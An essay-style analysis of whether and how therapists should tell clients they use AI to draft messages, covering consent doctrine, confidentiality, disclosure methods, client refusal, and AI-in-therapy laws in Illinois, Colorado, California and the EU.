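A therapist who discloses AI use is likely to lose some trust, and one whose client finds out is likely to lose more. Whether this gives her a selfish reason to be honest depends on how likely the client is to find out. Shaw and Bell's scores allow a rough calculation for text chats. If Ruth discloses, she loses 2.89 points. If she hides her AI use, she loses 4.80 points if Ana finds out and nothing if Ana never suspects, since readers trust an undetected alteration as much as a person's own words. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) also makes this last point. If the probability of discovery is *p*, Ruth loses an average of 4.80 × *p* points by hiding it, which is less than 2.89 whenever *p* is below about 60%.

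Ana is probably far less likely than that to see through any single message, but therapy consists of many messages. Suppose each one has a 2% chance of giving Ruth away, through a leftover instruction, a strange phrase or a shared screen. The chance that at least one of *n* messages does so is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which passes 60% at the 46th message. A therapist who writes every week would reach that point within a year. The 2% is invented, and the scores come from imagined therapy, so the calculation isn't enough to decide what Ruth should do. It does show why covert use might benefit a service that sends each person two messages but be too risky in long-term therapy.

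Someone who cares only about approval would see it this way. But Ana's interest in knowing whose understanding she is relying on is just as strong when she is unlikely to find out. If anything, the clients least able to detect AI most need to be told.

The calculation also leaves out therapists who write every word themselves. Dibia describes research on a "Replicant Effect", in which people start to distrust texts when they believe that some are AI-generated but can't tell which. In earlier research that the LinkedIn paper summarises, people rated Airbnb hosts as less trustworthy when their profiles were labelled as the work of an AI writing assistant, although humans had written all of them. On the Indian helpline, suspicion more than tripled in ten months among clients of counsellors who weren't using AI. Public stories of covert use and people's growing familiarity with chatbots may have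 contributed, though Shah and colleagues didn't test the causes.

A counsellor facing this suspicion can offer little except her word. Someone with something to hide would also write "I am a real person", and one helpline client seemed to have this in mind when asking the counsellor not to lie. More than half of the clients who got a reassurance became less suspicious, so most of them were probably still willing to believe a stranger's unsupported statement. If clients learn of many cases in which such a statement was false, it will reassure fewer of them, even when it is true.

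## Informed consent: what a client should be told, and how

Clients have more reason to trust what a therapist says about her messages if she says it before they become suspicious. Telling clients early also gives them a chance to object, and therapists already have a procedure for that. Before treatment starts they ask for informed consent, which means the client agrees freely, after hearing and understanding enough to decide. Consent can make an otherwise wrong act acceptable, such as cutting someone open to remove an appendix. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, call this its "morally transformative nature".

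No therapist can mention everything that affects a treatment, so she needs some way to decide what a client has to know.

### Three tests of what a client must know

Courts have developed three tests for what patients must be told, mostly in cases about medical procedures. Cohen (2020), in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, describes the two that American states use, in roughly equal numbers. One is based on professional custom. In Natanson v. Kline (1960), the Kansas Supreme Court required doctors to tell patients only what a reasonable practitioner would tell them in similar circumstances. The other is based on what a reasonable patient needs to know. It comes from Canterbury v. Spence (1972), a case about a young man who had back surgery without being told that it could paralyse him. The court held that doctors must mention a risk if it is "material", meaning that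 a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant when deciding whether to go ahead.

British law goes further than the reasonable-person test. Pruski (2024), in *AI-Enhanced Healthcare*, explains that under Montgomery v Lanarkshire (2015) a doctor must disclose the risks covered by that test, and also any risk the doctor knows, or should know, that the particular patient would consider significant.

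Suppose Ana once told Ruth that a former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to write his apologies, and that finding out hurt more than what he was apologising for. The table shows how the tests apply to four messages Ruth might send Ana.

| Message | Professional custom | A reasonable client | Ana in particular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic appointment reminder | no need to tell | no need to tell | no need to tell |
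| Ruth's own reply, with the spelling corrected by a program | no need to tell | no need to tell | no need to tell |
| Friendly AI draft about a changed appointment | no need to tell | probably no need | tell |
| AI draft about her sister's "at least I tried" remark | no need until telling becomes usual | probably tell | tell |

Professional custom gives little guidance on disclosure because therapists have not settled on a practice. Cohen calls this a "bootstrap problem" that comes with any new technology. If most therapists don't tell clients about their drafts, silence meets a standard based on custom, and will continue to meet it as long as most therapists stay silent.

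The reasonable client probably doesn't care who worded a note about a changed appointment. The reply about the sister's remark is different, because what it seems to show about Ruth could affect whether the client stays. But information isn't material just because a client wants it. Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) cites a survey in which 63% of American adults said it was very true that they would want to be notified about AI in their care. Some of them would presumably welcome the notice and still decide to accept the same care.

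The particular client can differ a good deal from the reasonable one. In the interviews and focus groups for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, one patient said of the doctor's AI, "It's his tool, he doesn't need to tell me." Another wanted to know whether AI had influenced the doctor's opinion. Ruth can apply this test to Ana only because the boyfriend happened to come up in a session, and with most clients she would have to ask.

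These tests don't yet amount to a legal duty to mention AI. Cohen concludes that American doctors who say nothing about it will usually not violate informed consent law. A patient who sues normally has to show that an undisclosed risk materialised and that a warning would have changed the decision. Some states also require informed consent only for surgery and other invasive procedures. In Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), the law professor Sara Gerke likewise finds no duty in most cases under current doctrine. Cohen finds it plausible that a doctor who falsely denies using AI when a patient asks would be an exception. Some legislatures have started to require consent for AI in therapy.

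Pruski adds that the Montgomery judgment concerns risks, and that a patient's dislike of AI doesn't make a procedure riskier. That is a good point about reading scans, but it is weaker in therapy, where the therapeutic alliance is part of the treatment. If a client would trust Ruth less on finding out about her drafts, then covert drafting could harm the therapy.

### The case for telling the client

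Ana chose Ruth, and courts have protected choices like that. In Perna v. Pirozzi (1983), a man with kidney stones said he had asked for a particular urologist to operate on him. Two colleagues from the same practice operated instead, on a day when that urologist was off duty. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that a patient "has the right to know who will operate".

Cohen considers whether the same reasoning could cover AI, and imagines a patient who consults a famous diagnostician but gets a junior colleague's diagnosis. The analogy is stronger when a doctor adopts the AI's recommendation automatically than when the doctor treats it as one consideration among several. Cohen isn't sure that a court would accept the analogy, partly because patients expect the doctor they chose to operate personally more than they expect that doctor to work out a recommendation personally.

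Clients probably expect it of a therapist's replies too, so the analogy may suit therapy better than it suits diagnosis. The model has done the part of the work Ana chose Ruth for if Ruth glances at the draft about Ana's sister and sends it, but not if Ruth has worked out her answer and borrows a phrase from the draft.

A client also can't refuse something she doesn't know about. In his thesis *Data over dialogue* (2025), the philosopher Joshua Hatherley argues that clinicians must disclose AI systems that recommend treatments, partly so that patients can use a right to refuse them. Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm have defended such a right. One of the young clients interviewed for *I Don't Trust AI* said they would stop seeing a counsellor who used AI in or around their sessions.

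Cavalier and colleagues argue that clinicians should disclose AI use whatever a client would do in response. Patients already have less power than their clinicians, and hiding relevant facts about their care makes the imbalance worse. Cavalier and colleagues hold this view even though the AI label slightly lowered satisfaction in their own survey. The imbalance is larger in therapy, since Ana tells Ruth about her family and fears and learns very little about Ruth in return.

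### The case against a general duty

Hatherley has also made the fullest case against an obligation to disclose. In *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, Hatherley (2024) rejects the arguments for one based on risk, patients' rights, materiality and autonomy. The paper is about whether clinicians do something wrong by not telling patients, and leaves open whether telling them would be better.

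**Other influences go unmentioned.** Hatherley borrows Cohen's list of influences on a doctor's judgement that patients aren't told about, such as vague memories of a lecture, recent journal articles and the last 30 patients. It would be odd for Ruth to tell Ana that a reply owes something to a workshop she attended in 2019. But Hatherley's argument is limited to systems that inform a clinician, who then decides. The workshop affected the reply by changing how Ruth thinks, whereas an AI draft can reach Ana without affecting Ruth's thinking at all.

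*Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, a review, makes a similar distinction. Its questions for deciding what to disclose include whether a system's output reaches the patient. Routine grammar correction of a text that a clinician has approved may need no individual notice, though the institution should be open about using it. The comparison with spelling checkers therefore supports not notifying clients individually when a program corrects Ruth's sentences, but gives little support when the program writes them.

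**Patients' preferences can be a bad guide to what must be disclosed.** Hatherley points out that in a homophobic society many patients might refuse a gay doctor, but doctors wouldn't be obliged to disclose their sexuality. So information isn't material just because it would change patients' minds. That is right, but reading Ana's message and working out an answer is much of what Ana pays her therapist for, while the therapist's sexuality isn't part of the service.

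Hatherley also wrote that nobody had yet shown people to be averse to clinicians who use AI, rather than to AI itself. Experiments by Schilke and Reimann and therapy scenarios tested by Shaw and Bell have since provided some evidence of this aversion. Hatherley could still answer that the aversion is irrational when the system performs better, and that a reasonable patient wouldn't share it. That answer works for a scan, where the patient wants the correct result from any source, but not for a client who wants her own therapist's attention, because her preference doesn't rest on a mistake about accuracy.

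In *Materiality and practicality* (2024), a reply to Hatherley, Pruski agrees that doctors shouldn't have to volunteer the information but finds problems in Hatherley's treatment of materiality. Pruski also suggests that in a democracy, most people's wish to be told might be reason enough to require disclosure. That could justify a new rule, but it wouldn't show that therapists did wrong before the rule existed.

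According to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*, the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello and colleagues warn that disclosing every tool is impractical and can overwhelm patients and erode their trust. Spector-Bagdady and London observe that consent forms have grown so long that patients rarely read or understand them. They also describe "front-door consent", where the patient must sign or go without care at that clinic. If Ana's intake form has thirty clauses about billing and cancellations, she will probably miss the one about AI.

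This is a reason to leave out trivial uses, so that clients notice the ones that matter. Gerke calls for "proportionate transparency", and *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* similarly says the amount of disclosure should depend on how much the information matters. It recommends that doctors tell patients when AI meaningfully influences counselling, but it doesn't ask for a signed form for every background program.

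**A notice can protect the clinic instead of the client.** Hatherley's most useful objection is that clinics could treat disclosure as an excuse. If a system is unsafe, doctors shouldn't use it, and telling patients about the danger shifts responsibility onto people who can't do anything about it. Spector-Bagdady and London agree that consent can't make up for a poor tool. If the drafts at Ruth's clinic tend to miss hints of suicidal thoughts, mentioning the drafts in the intake form doesn't make that acceptable. But the clinic can both check its drafts and tell clients about them, so the objection doesn't make disclosure unnecessary.

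**Telling clients that a machine wrote a message may make it less effective.** People feel less heard when they learn this, and defenders of secret placebos similarly argue that disclosure weakens a pill's effect. The size of the loss depends partly on when and how the client is told. A label under a message of sympathy is likely to do more harm than a remark in the first session, though no study has compared them.

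Despite the objections, a therapist still has a narrower duty to tell the client when a program supplies the substance of messages that the client will read as personal. For reminders and corrected spelling, a general statement that the service uses such programs is enough, provided that no confidential client information is entered into them.

### Confidentiality

Suppose Ana, a client, writes to her therapist, Ruth, that she has started drinking again and that her sister doesn't know. Ruth pastes the message into ChatGPT, dislikes the draft and writes her own reply. Ana has no complaint about who wrote the reply, but her message, including a fact about her family, went to an outside company before Ruth had decided whether to use the draft.

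A clinic that runs a model on its own computers, as Lamm's Danish researchers did, keeps clients' words in the building but still owes clients an explanation of who writes the messages. Privacy and authorship are separate matters, so settling one with a client doesn't settle the other.

Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, argue that patients have strong claims over what happens to their health information and much less clear claims over the tools a clinician uses to think. They advise clinicians to tell patients whether their information is processed outside the institution, and not to enter identifiable details into a public language model unless the institution has approved it and safeguards are in place.

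Removing the client's name may not be enough to hide their identity. A whole message about a bus, a sister and a father's remark about exams could identify Ana to somebody who knows her, while a short note such as "Client missed Tuesday, was going to try the bus alone" reveals very little.

Sharing Ana's email with an AI company differs from sending it through the companies that run her account and Ruth's, because Ana knows about the email companies and chose to write by email, whereas Ruth alone decided to use ChatGPT. The difference is smaller if the clinic has a contract with the AI provider like the one it has with the company that stores its records. A plain statement at intake might then be enough. Some grammar programs also process text on the company's own servers, so the comparison with spelling checkers needs care here.

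NPR's *Therapists are using AI to take notes* shows how much the timing of consent can matter. Molly Quinn, a librarian in Arkansas, had seen her therapist for two years when the therapist mentioned trying an AI note-taking tool. Quinn asked to research it first, because she wanted to know whether her words would stay on the device or go to the cloud. Halfway through that session, she noticed that the therapist had stopped taking notes and that an iPad was recording them. She cancelled her next appointment. The therapist offered to stop using the tool, but Quinn no longer trusted her and found another therapist. This is a single case about notes, but a client whose message has gone into a chatbot is in the same position, because her therapist can promise not to do it again but can't take the message back.

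Quinn's question is a good guide to what clients need to hear. *Ethical Decision-Making Guidelines for Mental Health Clinicians* recommends that clinicians explain what kind of tool they use, how it collects, stores and analyses data, and what outside companies do with that data. Some companies can provide these details. Berries, which makes a note-taking program for therapists, told NPR that it deletes audio immediately, keeps transcripts on servers in the United States and doesn't use them to train its models. In the same NPR report, the ethicist Kellie Owens warned that systems can comply fully with American health privacy law and still suffer major breaches. Therapists can therefore tell clients what the company has promised, but shouldn't tell them that their data is completely safe.

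### Five ways to tell a client

Suppose Ana's grandmother dies, and Ana writes to tell her therapist, Ruth. A model drafts four sentences of sympathy, and Ruth changes one sentence and sends the message. The same day, the clinic's system uses the model to write a reminder of Tuesday's appointment. How Ruth told Ana about AI determines what Ana knows about the two messages and what she can refuse.

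| How Ruth tells Ana | Condolence message | Appointment reminder | What Ana can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause in the intake form | She may remember that the clinic uses AI for "some communications". | the same | often nothing, unless she goes elsewhere |
| Conversation in an early session | She knows roughly how Ruth uses drafts, though bereavement may not have come up. | She knows that a program writes it. | any use that they discuss |
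| Label on each message | She learns about the AI while reading Ruth's sympathy. | She learns something that hardly interests her. | future drafts |
| Truthful answer on request | She learns the truth if she asks. | She is unlikely to ask. | future drafts |
| Agreement on which messages AI may draft | She knows whether Ruth may use a draft for this. | She knows that a program may write it. | each type of message, in advance |

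The intake clause is the easiest option for the clinic but tells Ana the least. Owens says a large body of research shows that a signed form doesn't mean a person has made an informed choice, because people scroll past the text or feel pressured to agree. The clause is still useful as a record of what Ruth has explained aloud.

The conversation can be short. *Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* proposes a version for doctors that takes 60 to 90 seconds. The doctor says in one sentence that AI will assist and a human remains responsible, then spends half a minute summarizing the tool's purpose and limits. The patient can look up more detail. The doctor then asks the patient to explain in their own words what the AI adds. Ruth could say, "I sometimes use a program to draft practical messages, like a change of time. I write anything personal myself, and what you tell me doesn't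 go into it. Is that all right with you?" She could then ask Ana to explain this in her own words, since most people would learn less than that from a form.

Of the five, only a label always gives Ana information about the particular message she is reading. But "drafted with AI and reviewed by Ruth" leaves out how much of the message is Ruth's, which is what Ana would most want to know. The label also comes after the model has processed Ana's news about her grandmother. If every reminder had a label, she would probably learn to ignore them, including the one on the condolence message.

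Ruth owes Ana a truthful answer if Ana asks, whatever else she does. But disclosing only when asked is weak because, as Cohen notes, few patients will know to ask. The clients who trust their therapist most may be the least likely to ask.

Agreeing in advance on which types of message AI may draft gives Ana the most control. Cavalier and colleagues call a similar option, in which each patient chooses how much to hear about AI, ethically reasonable but hard in practice. It is hard for a health system with many thousands of patients, but Ruth needs only a line in Ana's file saying that AI may draft messages about scheduling and nothing else.

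Such agreements may still not cover every case. Ana may answer a reminder with "Tuesday's fine, sorry I've been such a mess", which makes an exchange about scheduling personal. She may also not have thought about bereavement when she made the agreement. Ruth can handle both cases by writing the message herself whenever she isn't sure the agreement covers it. The *Ethical Decision-Making Guidelines* treat consent as ongoing and revocable, so Ana can change the list later.

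In continuing therapy, a short conversation that ends in such an agreement is the best of the five options, because Ana can refuse before any of her words are shared outside the session. A label is more useful where that conversation wasn't possible, as on a crisis line.

### Clients in crisis and young clients

American law excuses doctors from getting informed consent in an emergency. By the same reasoning, a counsellor could wait until someone with pills on the table is safe before explaining the drafts. But the exception lasts only as long as the emergency, and many people who contact crisis lines are lonely or upset and in no immediate danger. A counsellor can tell them about the drafts during the conversation.

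Confidentiality can't wait in the same way, because a client's words go to the model as soon as the counsellor asks for a draft. The service has to protect those words beforehand, for example by running the model on its own computers or using a provider whose contract forbids it to keep the text. If the service asked a suicidal person to accept weaker protection, it would be relying on a signature instead of making the system safe, which Spector-Bagdady and London object to.

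A crisis line could also open each conversation with two sentences: "You're texting with a trained volunteer. A program may suggest wording to them." Some clients will miss this, as some on the Indian helpline seem to have missed its automated messages, so the counsellors need to be ready to answer truthfully if asked.

When the client is a minor, a parent often signs the consent form, but the child reads the messages. A fifteen-year-old whose mother agreed to AI drafts in September may not know about them when a reply arrives in March. The *Ethical Decision-Making Guidelines* note that the professional codes already require clinicians to seek consent in language suited to the client's stage of development, so Ruth would have to tell the teenager as well as the mother, and in simpler terms. A journal article on a Californian law about chatbots and minors, quoted by the Greenwall Foundation,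 warns against disclosures designed for "optics or box checking". A notice that a teenager clicks away would be an example.

Parent and child may also disagree. If the mother accepts drafts and the teenager doesn't, Ruth can write the messages herself. If the teenager doesn't mind but the mother objects to an outside company having the messages, Ruth should keep them out of the program, since the treatment may depend on the mother's consent. Ruth also has to be careful about what she asks the mother to approve. A list of permitted topics that includes "messages about self-harm" could reveal to the mother something her child said in confidence.

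### Whether a client can refuse

Consent means little if the client can't refuse. The World Health Organization's guidance, which Pruski quotes, is that nobody should lose essential services for withholding consent to AI. Pruski doubts that health services can promise this indefinitely, because hospitals don't offer patients manual alternatives to processes they have already automated. Hatherley adds that, to let patients refuse, a hospital would have to maintain two systems, one with AI and one without, at the expense of other care.

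Temsah and colleagues distinguish two kinds of refusal. A client may ask a clinician not to do something, such as send her words to an outside company, and that request has considerable weight. She may instead ask an institution to provide something, such as staff and time for a separate service without AI, which is harder to justify when others have to wait.

A client who refuses AI drafts is usually making a request of the first kind. A hospital can't easily remove machine learning from a scanner, but Ruth can close the program and type the message herself. For a therapist who uses drafts now and then, honoring the refusal takes only a few more minutes, and she has no good reason to ignore it.

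Refusals are harder to accommodate when a service has planned its staffing around drafts. In the earlier example, drafts let a therapist answer 50 clients in five hours instead of 30. Each client who refuses takes four extra minutes, so three refusals use the time she would need to answer two other clients. If five clients refuse, she can answer 46 in total, which a service could reasonably absorb. If nearly everyone refused, the service would be back to about 30 clients and a longer waiting list, though it would also have learned that its clients didn't want replies written from drafts.

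A service can also let clients refuse but make refusing unattractive. Temsah and colleagues say that clients who refuse shouldn't be coerced or given worse care, and that clinicians should explain any real consequences, such as slower replies. If an online programme answers most clients within a day but takes up to a week to answer those who refuse drafts, a distressed client will probably accept the drafts. The programme should shorten the wait if it can. If it can't, it should tell clients about the delay before they choose, and let them change their minds without starting again.

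## Laws and professional rules on AI-written messages to clients

Until 2025, American therapists who drafted messages with AI were mainly subject to general rules on confidentiality, consent and malpractice. Several states have since passed statutes about AI in therapy, most of them aimed at chatbots. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903* (2026), an analysis of one such bill, gives the usual justification, that people rely on "AI therapists" that no clinician oversees, sometimes with tragic results. Lawmakers were not mainly concerned with licensed therapists who send clients AI-written messages under their own names, and the statutes fit that practice awkwardly.

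### How the statutes sort uses of AI

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* took effect on 1 August 2025, and lawmakers in Colorado and California reused much of its wording. The act sorts the work around therapy into three categories. The table adds an example of each from Ruth's work with Ana.

| Category | Illinois definition, in brief | Tasks on the statutory list | Example |
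|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative support | help for a therapist that does "not involve communication" | scheduling, reminders, billing, messages about logistics | "Your usual time is free next week." |
| Supplementary support | help that is neither administrative nor therapeutic communication | therapy notes, tracking progress, finding referrals | a summary of Tuesday's session for Ana's file |
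| Therapeutic communication | interaction meant to "diagnose, treat, or address" someone's mental health concerns | reflecting feelings, giving guidance, offering empathy | "What was it about 'at least I tried' that made it worse?" |

The first definition contradicts itself by excluding communication from administrative support while listing "drafting general communications related to therapy logistics that do not include therapeutic advice" as an administrative task. Colorado's lawmakers fixed this by excluding only *therapeutic* communication.

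A short message can also fall into two categories at once. Ruth's first note to Ana ended with "How did the bus ride go? Your usual time is free next week." The second sentence is logistics, but the first is about the central task of Ana's treatment. A clinic that lets software write its logistics messages would have to leave out that question, which was the most important part of the note.

These rules don't cover ordinary templates. Colorado's act covers a system that "infers from the inputs the system receives how to generate outputs", and software that copies a name and a date into a fixed text does not infer anything. A hospital can therefore keep sending everyone the same caring card. If a language model wrote a different card for each person, the hospital would be using AI to offer emotional support to people in distress, which the Illinois and Colorado definitions both treat as therapeutic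 communication.

### One email, four sets of rules

Suppose Ana emails Ruth on a Sunday evening: "I didn't leave the house all weekend. I think my sister has given up on me, and I don't blame her." Ruth pastes this into a language model and gets a draft: "I'm so sorry the weekend was this hard, Ana. It sounds as if you're feeling hopeless and ashamed. Try walking as far as the bus stop tomorrow, and we can talk about it on Tuesday." Ruth deletes "hopeless and", because Ana didn't write that, and sends the rest.

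The email offers sympathy, names a feeling and gives advice, so nearly all of it is therapeutic communication. The table shows how the rules in four places would apply to Ruth.

| Place | May Ruth send it? | Must she tell Ana that AI drafted it? | Where the text is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | probably not | no | whether drafting counts as communicating, and what "detect emotions" covers |
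| Colorado | open to argument | no, but she must give Ana written notice of what therapists may not do with AI | whether a program that drafts an email "interacts" with the client |
| California | yes | no, if she read and reviewed it | whether the disclosure rule reaches a therapist in solo practice |
| European Union | yes | no, but she must tell Ana who receives her data | little, for a private email that a person sends |

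None of the four makes Ruth tell Ana who wrote the email. Two of them may forbid her to send it.

### Illinois

Under the Illinois act, a licensed therapist may not let AI "directly interact with clients in any form of therapeutic communication". Ruth can argue that she didn't, because the model wrote to her and she wrote to Ana. The act also allows AI to produce therapeutic recommendations if a therapist reviews and approves them, and Ruth reviewed the suggestion about the bus stop.

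But the same section lets Ruth use AI *only* for administrative or supplementary support, and the definitions exclude therapeutic communication from both. Lawmakers would have had no reason to limit drafting to messages about logistics if a draft were merely preparation and communication began only when Ruth pressed "send". The rule on recommendations also fits the stricter reading, since a model could suggest the walk to Ruth, who could approve the idea and put it to Ana in her own words.

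Under the stricter reading, Ruth might break the law by letting a grammar program tidy a reply that she had written herself, because many of these programs now run on language models. That reading also goes further than the act's stated purpose of protecting people from "unlicensed or unqualified providers, including unregulated artificial intelligence systems", since Ruth has a licence. A court could prefer the looser reading for these reasons, but the wording favours the stricter one, and a careful therapist in Illinois would write to Ana herself.

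The act also bars therapists from letting AI "detect emotions or mental states", which is another problem for Ruth. It doesn't define "detect", and the model did infer from Ana's two sentences that she felt ashamed, though lawmakers may have been thinking of software that analyses faces or voices. Reviewing the message doesn't help Ruth, because this clause, unlike the one on recommendations, has no exception for output that a therapist approves. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that language models restate the writer's situation or feelings in nearly every supportive reply, so a broad reading of "detect" would rule out almost any generated message of sympathy.

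The act is much less strict about disclosure. A therapist needs written notice and consent only when she uses AI for supplementary support and the session is recorded or transcribed. That rule suits note-taking programs but is hard to apply to text-based therapy, where the messages are the session and the app stores them all. If a therapist on such a platform has a model summarise last month's messages, she may need the client's consent, depending on whether a stored chat counts as a recording.

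Where the consent rule applies, a client doesn't consent by accepting broad terms of use that mention AI among unrelated matters, or by closing a pop-up window. A clause about "some communications" in a long intake form, the weakest of the ways to tell Ana, would therefore not count as consent in Illinois. The law firm HeplerBroom advises therapists to do more than the act requires and explain in their consent forms how and why they use AI for any supplementary task. It also warns that the act covers therapists in other states who treat people in Illinois, which matters to online services.

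The act requires communications between therapist and client to stay confidential, except where the state's mental health confidentiality law requires disclosure. Ruth could break that rule by pasting Ana's email into a public chatbot, even if she threw the draft away. The limits on AI apply to "licensed professionals", a term that excludes physicians, so a psychiatrist who sent the same email would apparently not break them.

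### Colorado

The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026) took effect on 12 August 2026. It keeps the Illinois categories but applies a different rule to them. A therapist may let AI interact with a client in therapeutic communication if the therapist, client and AI system all interact in real time. The bill's definition of "synchronous" excludes "a review of an interaction after the interaction has occurred", so a clinic can't have a program talk to clients overnight and a therapist read the transcripts in the morning.

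Ruth has a better defence in Colorado than in Illinois, because Colorado's act does not use the word "only" to limit therapists to administrative and supplementary uses of AI. The act forbids them to use AI to "provide", "direct" or "guide" counselling, but makes an exception if the therapist is present in real time when the AI interacts with the client, and reviews and approves any therapeutic recommendation. Ruth meets both conditions unless drafting a reply to Ana counts as interacting with her. In that case she breaks the rule, because email isn't simultaneous.

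In ordinary speech, people who read a program's words only after someone else has edited them aren't interacting with the program. But Colorado's list of permitted drafting, like Illinois's, covers only logistics, which suggests that lawmakers saw drafting other messages as more than background work. It would also be strange if a therapist could avoid the real-time rule by clicking "approve" on fifty replies a night. A regulator might ask how much of the message was Ruth's, and she would have a weak answer if she had changed only two words.

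The real-time rule is meant to keep a therapist present when something goes wrong, and it does little to prevent deception. The Los Angeles therapist who typed his client's words into ChatGPT during a video session and picked from its answers would have a better case in Colorado than Ruth, because he, his client and the program were all active at once. The definition of "synchronous" requires active participation only from the client and the therapist. A court could decide that his client, who didn't know the program was there, could not have interacted with it, but the act doesn't settle the question. The rule also favours live chat, where a therapist has seconds to judge a draft, over email, where she can reread the client's message first.

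At first contact, Colorado therapists must give new clients written information about the act's prohibitions on AI in psychotherapy. Ana would learn from this what Ruth may not do with AI, but not how Ruth uses it. She might reasonably conclude that a program has no part in Ruth's emails. According to the official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Psychotherapy Artificial Intelligence Restrictions* (2026), therapists need informed written consent only when they use AI to record or transcribe sessions. A client who refuses or later withdraws that consent keeps her right to therapy.

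A separate part of the act applies to everyone, including companies. It makes it a deceptive trade practice to use words in an AI system's advertising, interface or output that imply a licensed therapist provides or endorses what the system produces. This plainly covers a chatbot that calls itself "Dr Ruth". Read literally, it could also cover a draft that ends with Ruth's name and licence, even though she did endorse it, because the clause has no exception for true statements.

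### Other American states

Nevada's Assembly Bill 406, in force since July 2025, is stricter than either. Therapists may not use AI in direct patient care. They may use it for administrative work such as scheduling, billing and managing records, if they check the results. Replying to a distressed client is not administrative work, so Ruth would probably break this law too.

Utah's lawmakers took nearly the opposite approach in the same year. Under House Bill 452, a company may offer a mental health chatbot if it discloses that the chatbot is AI. It must do so before the first use, when a user returns after more than seven days, and whenever a user asks. Koko's users and the clients on the Indian helpline had no legal right to a truthful answer when they asked. But the bill covers programs that hold conversations, so it doesn't apply to a therapist who sends AI drafts by hand. Another Utah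 law requires licensed professionals to disclose high-risk uses in which a client "interacts" with generative AI, which raises the same doubt as the Colorado act.

Other states address a cruder kind of deception, in which a person mistakes a program for a therapist. Since 2025, Maine has required businesses to notify consumers if a chatbot could lead a reasonable person to believe they are dealing with a human. Tennessee's 2026 law bars companies from advertising an AI system as a qualified mental health professional. Ana's mistake is different, since she really is writing to her therapist and is wrong only about where the reply came from.

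### California's rules on disclosure

Inside Privacy's *California Enacts Health AI Bill and Protections for Neural Data* describes AB 3030, a California law that has applied since January 2025 to health facilities, clinics, physicians' offices and group practices. If they use generative AI to write to patients about clinical information, the message must include a disclaimer that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human being. The disclaimer must appear at the beginning of a letter or email, and throughout a continuing online chat. Messages about appointments and bills don't need a disclaimer.

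No disclaimer is required if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message. Ruth read the email to Ana and changed two words, so she doesn't have to include one. The exception is sensible because patients most need to know that AI wrote a message when nobody has checked it.

But the exception is generous, given how quickly some reviewers approve drafts. A clinic must label a generated message that nobody has read, but not one that a tired clinician looked at for twenty seconds. A clinic can avoid the label by adding a reviewer, and nobody measures how carefully that reviewer reads. The law therefore lets patients tell fairly well whether any professional has seen a message, but not whether their therapist wrote it.

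AB 3030 also may not cover Ruth if she works alone. Its list of providers includes a physician's office and the office of a group practice, but it doesn't name a psychotherapist in private practice. Many therapists work that way, and their clients may have no right to a disclaimer even for messages that no one has reviewed.

In 2026 the California legislature tried to add a law specifically for therapy. Senator Steve Padilla's SB 903 had the same title as the Illinois act and at first resembled it closely. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) lists the California Psychological Association and the state's association of marriage and family therapists among the bill's sponsors. The board, which licenses many of the state's therapists, offered to support the bill if legislators amended it.

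Early drafts of the bill barred therapists outright from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions or detect emotions, according to CalMatters' *SB 903* (2026), which tracks the versions. The amended final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026), allowed AI to do these things, and to communicate with clients, if a licensed professional reviewed and approved the result. Legislators also left empathy and reassurance off the list of therapeutic communications, and counted as supplementary support any tool that "enhance[s] clinical capacity" while the therapist remains responsible for all communications. Ruth's email would very probably have been lawful under that text. She also wouldn't have had to tell Ana, because the bill required consent only for recording, transcribing, triage and screening.

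A therapist on a large platform may have no choice about using drafts, because her employer has built them into the software. SB 903 addressed this problem, which the other statutes mostly ignore. The bill protected her from discipline for violations caused solely by features of a tool that she had to use and couldn't control, and it made her employer responsible for using the tool lawfully.

The Senate passed the final version of SB 903 by 40 votes to none and the Assembly by 74 to one, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026. Both votes were far above the two thirds of each house needed to override a veto, but California legislators rarely attempt an override. On the same day, Newsom also vetoed AB 2575, which would have protected clinicians who override the recommendations of clinical software, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California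 kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026).

Newsom signed AB 1979. According to CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026), it requires clinics and group practices to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgement when software informs their care, and forbids them to let AI independently perform a clinical function that requires a licence. The ban doesn't apply to communication that takes no professional judgement, such as an automatic message that a patient's record has changed. A clinic that let a program answer Ana's Sunday email without anyone reading the reply first would probably break the law, because deciding how to answer a client who hasn't left the house all weekend takes professional judgement. Ruth's version, which she read and approved, would not break it.

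Another Californian law, AB 489, has been in force since January 2026. Hooper Lundy's *California's AB 489 Signed into Law* explains that it bars generative AI tools from using titles, letters after a name or phrases that imply clinical authority. The ban could cover a message that a program wrote and sent by itself with "Licensed Marriage and Family Therapist" under Ruth's name.

### The European Union

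The European Union's AI Act covers every sector. Article 50 sets transparency duties for several situations, and lawmakers scheduled these duties to apply from 2 August 2026.

- A company that supplies a chatbot must design it so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.
- A company that supplies a program for generating text, images or sound must mark the output in a form that machines can detect.
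- Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake, or to recognise emotions, must tell the people concerned.
- Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose this, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

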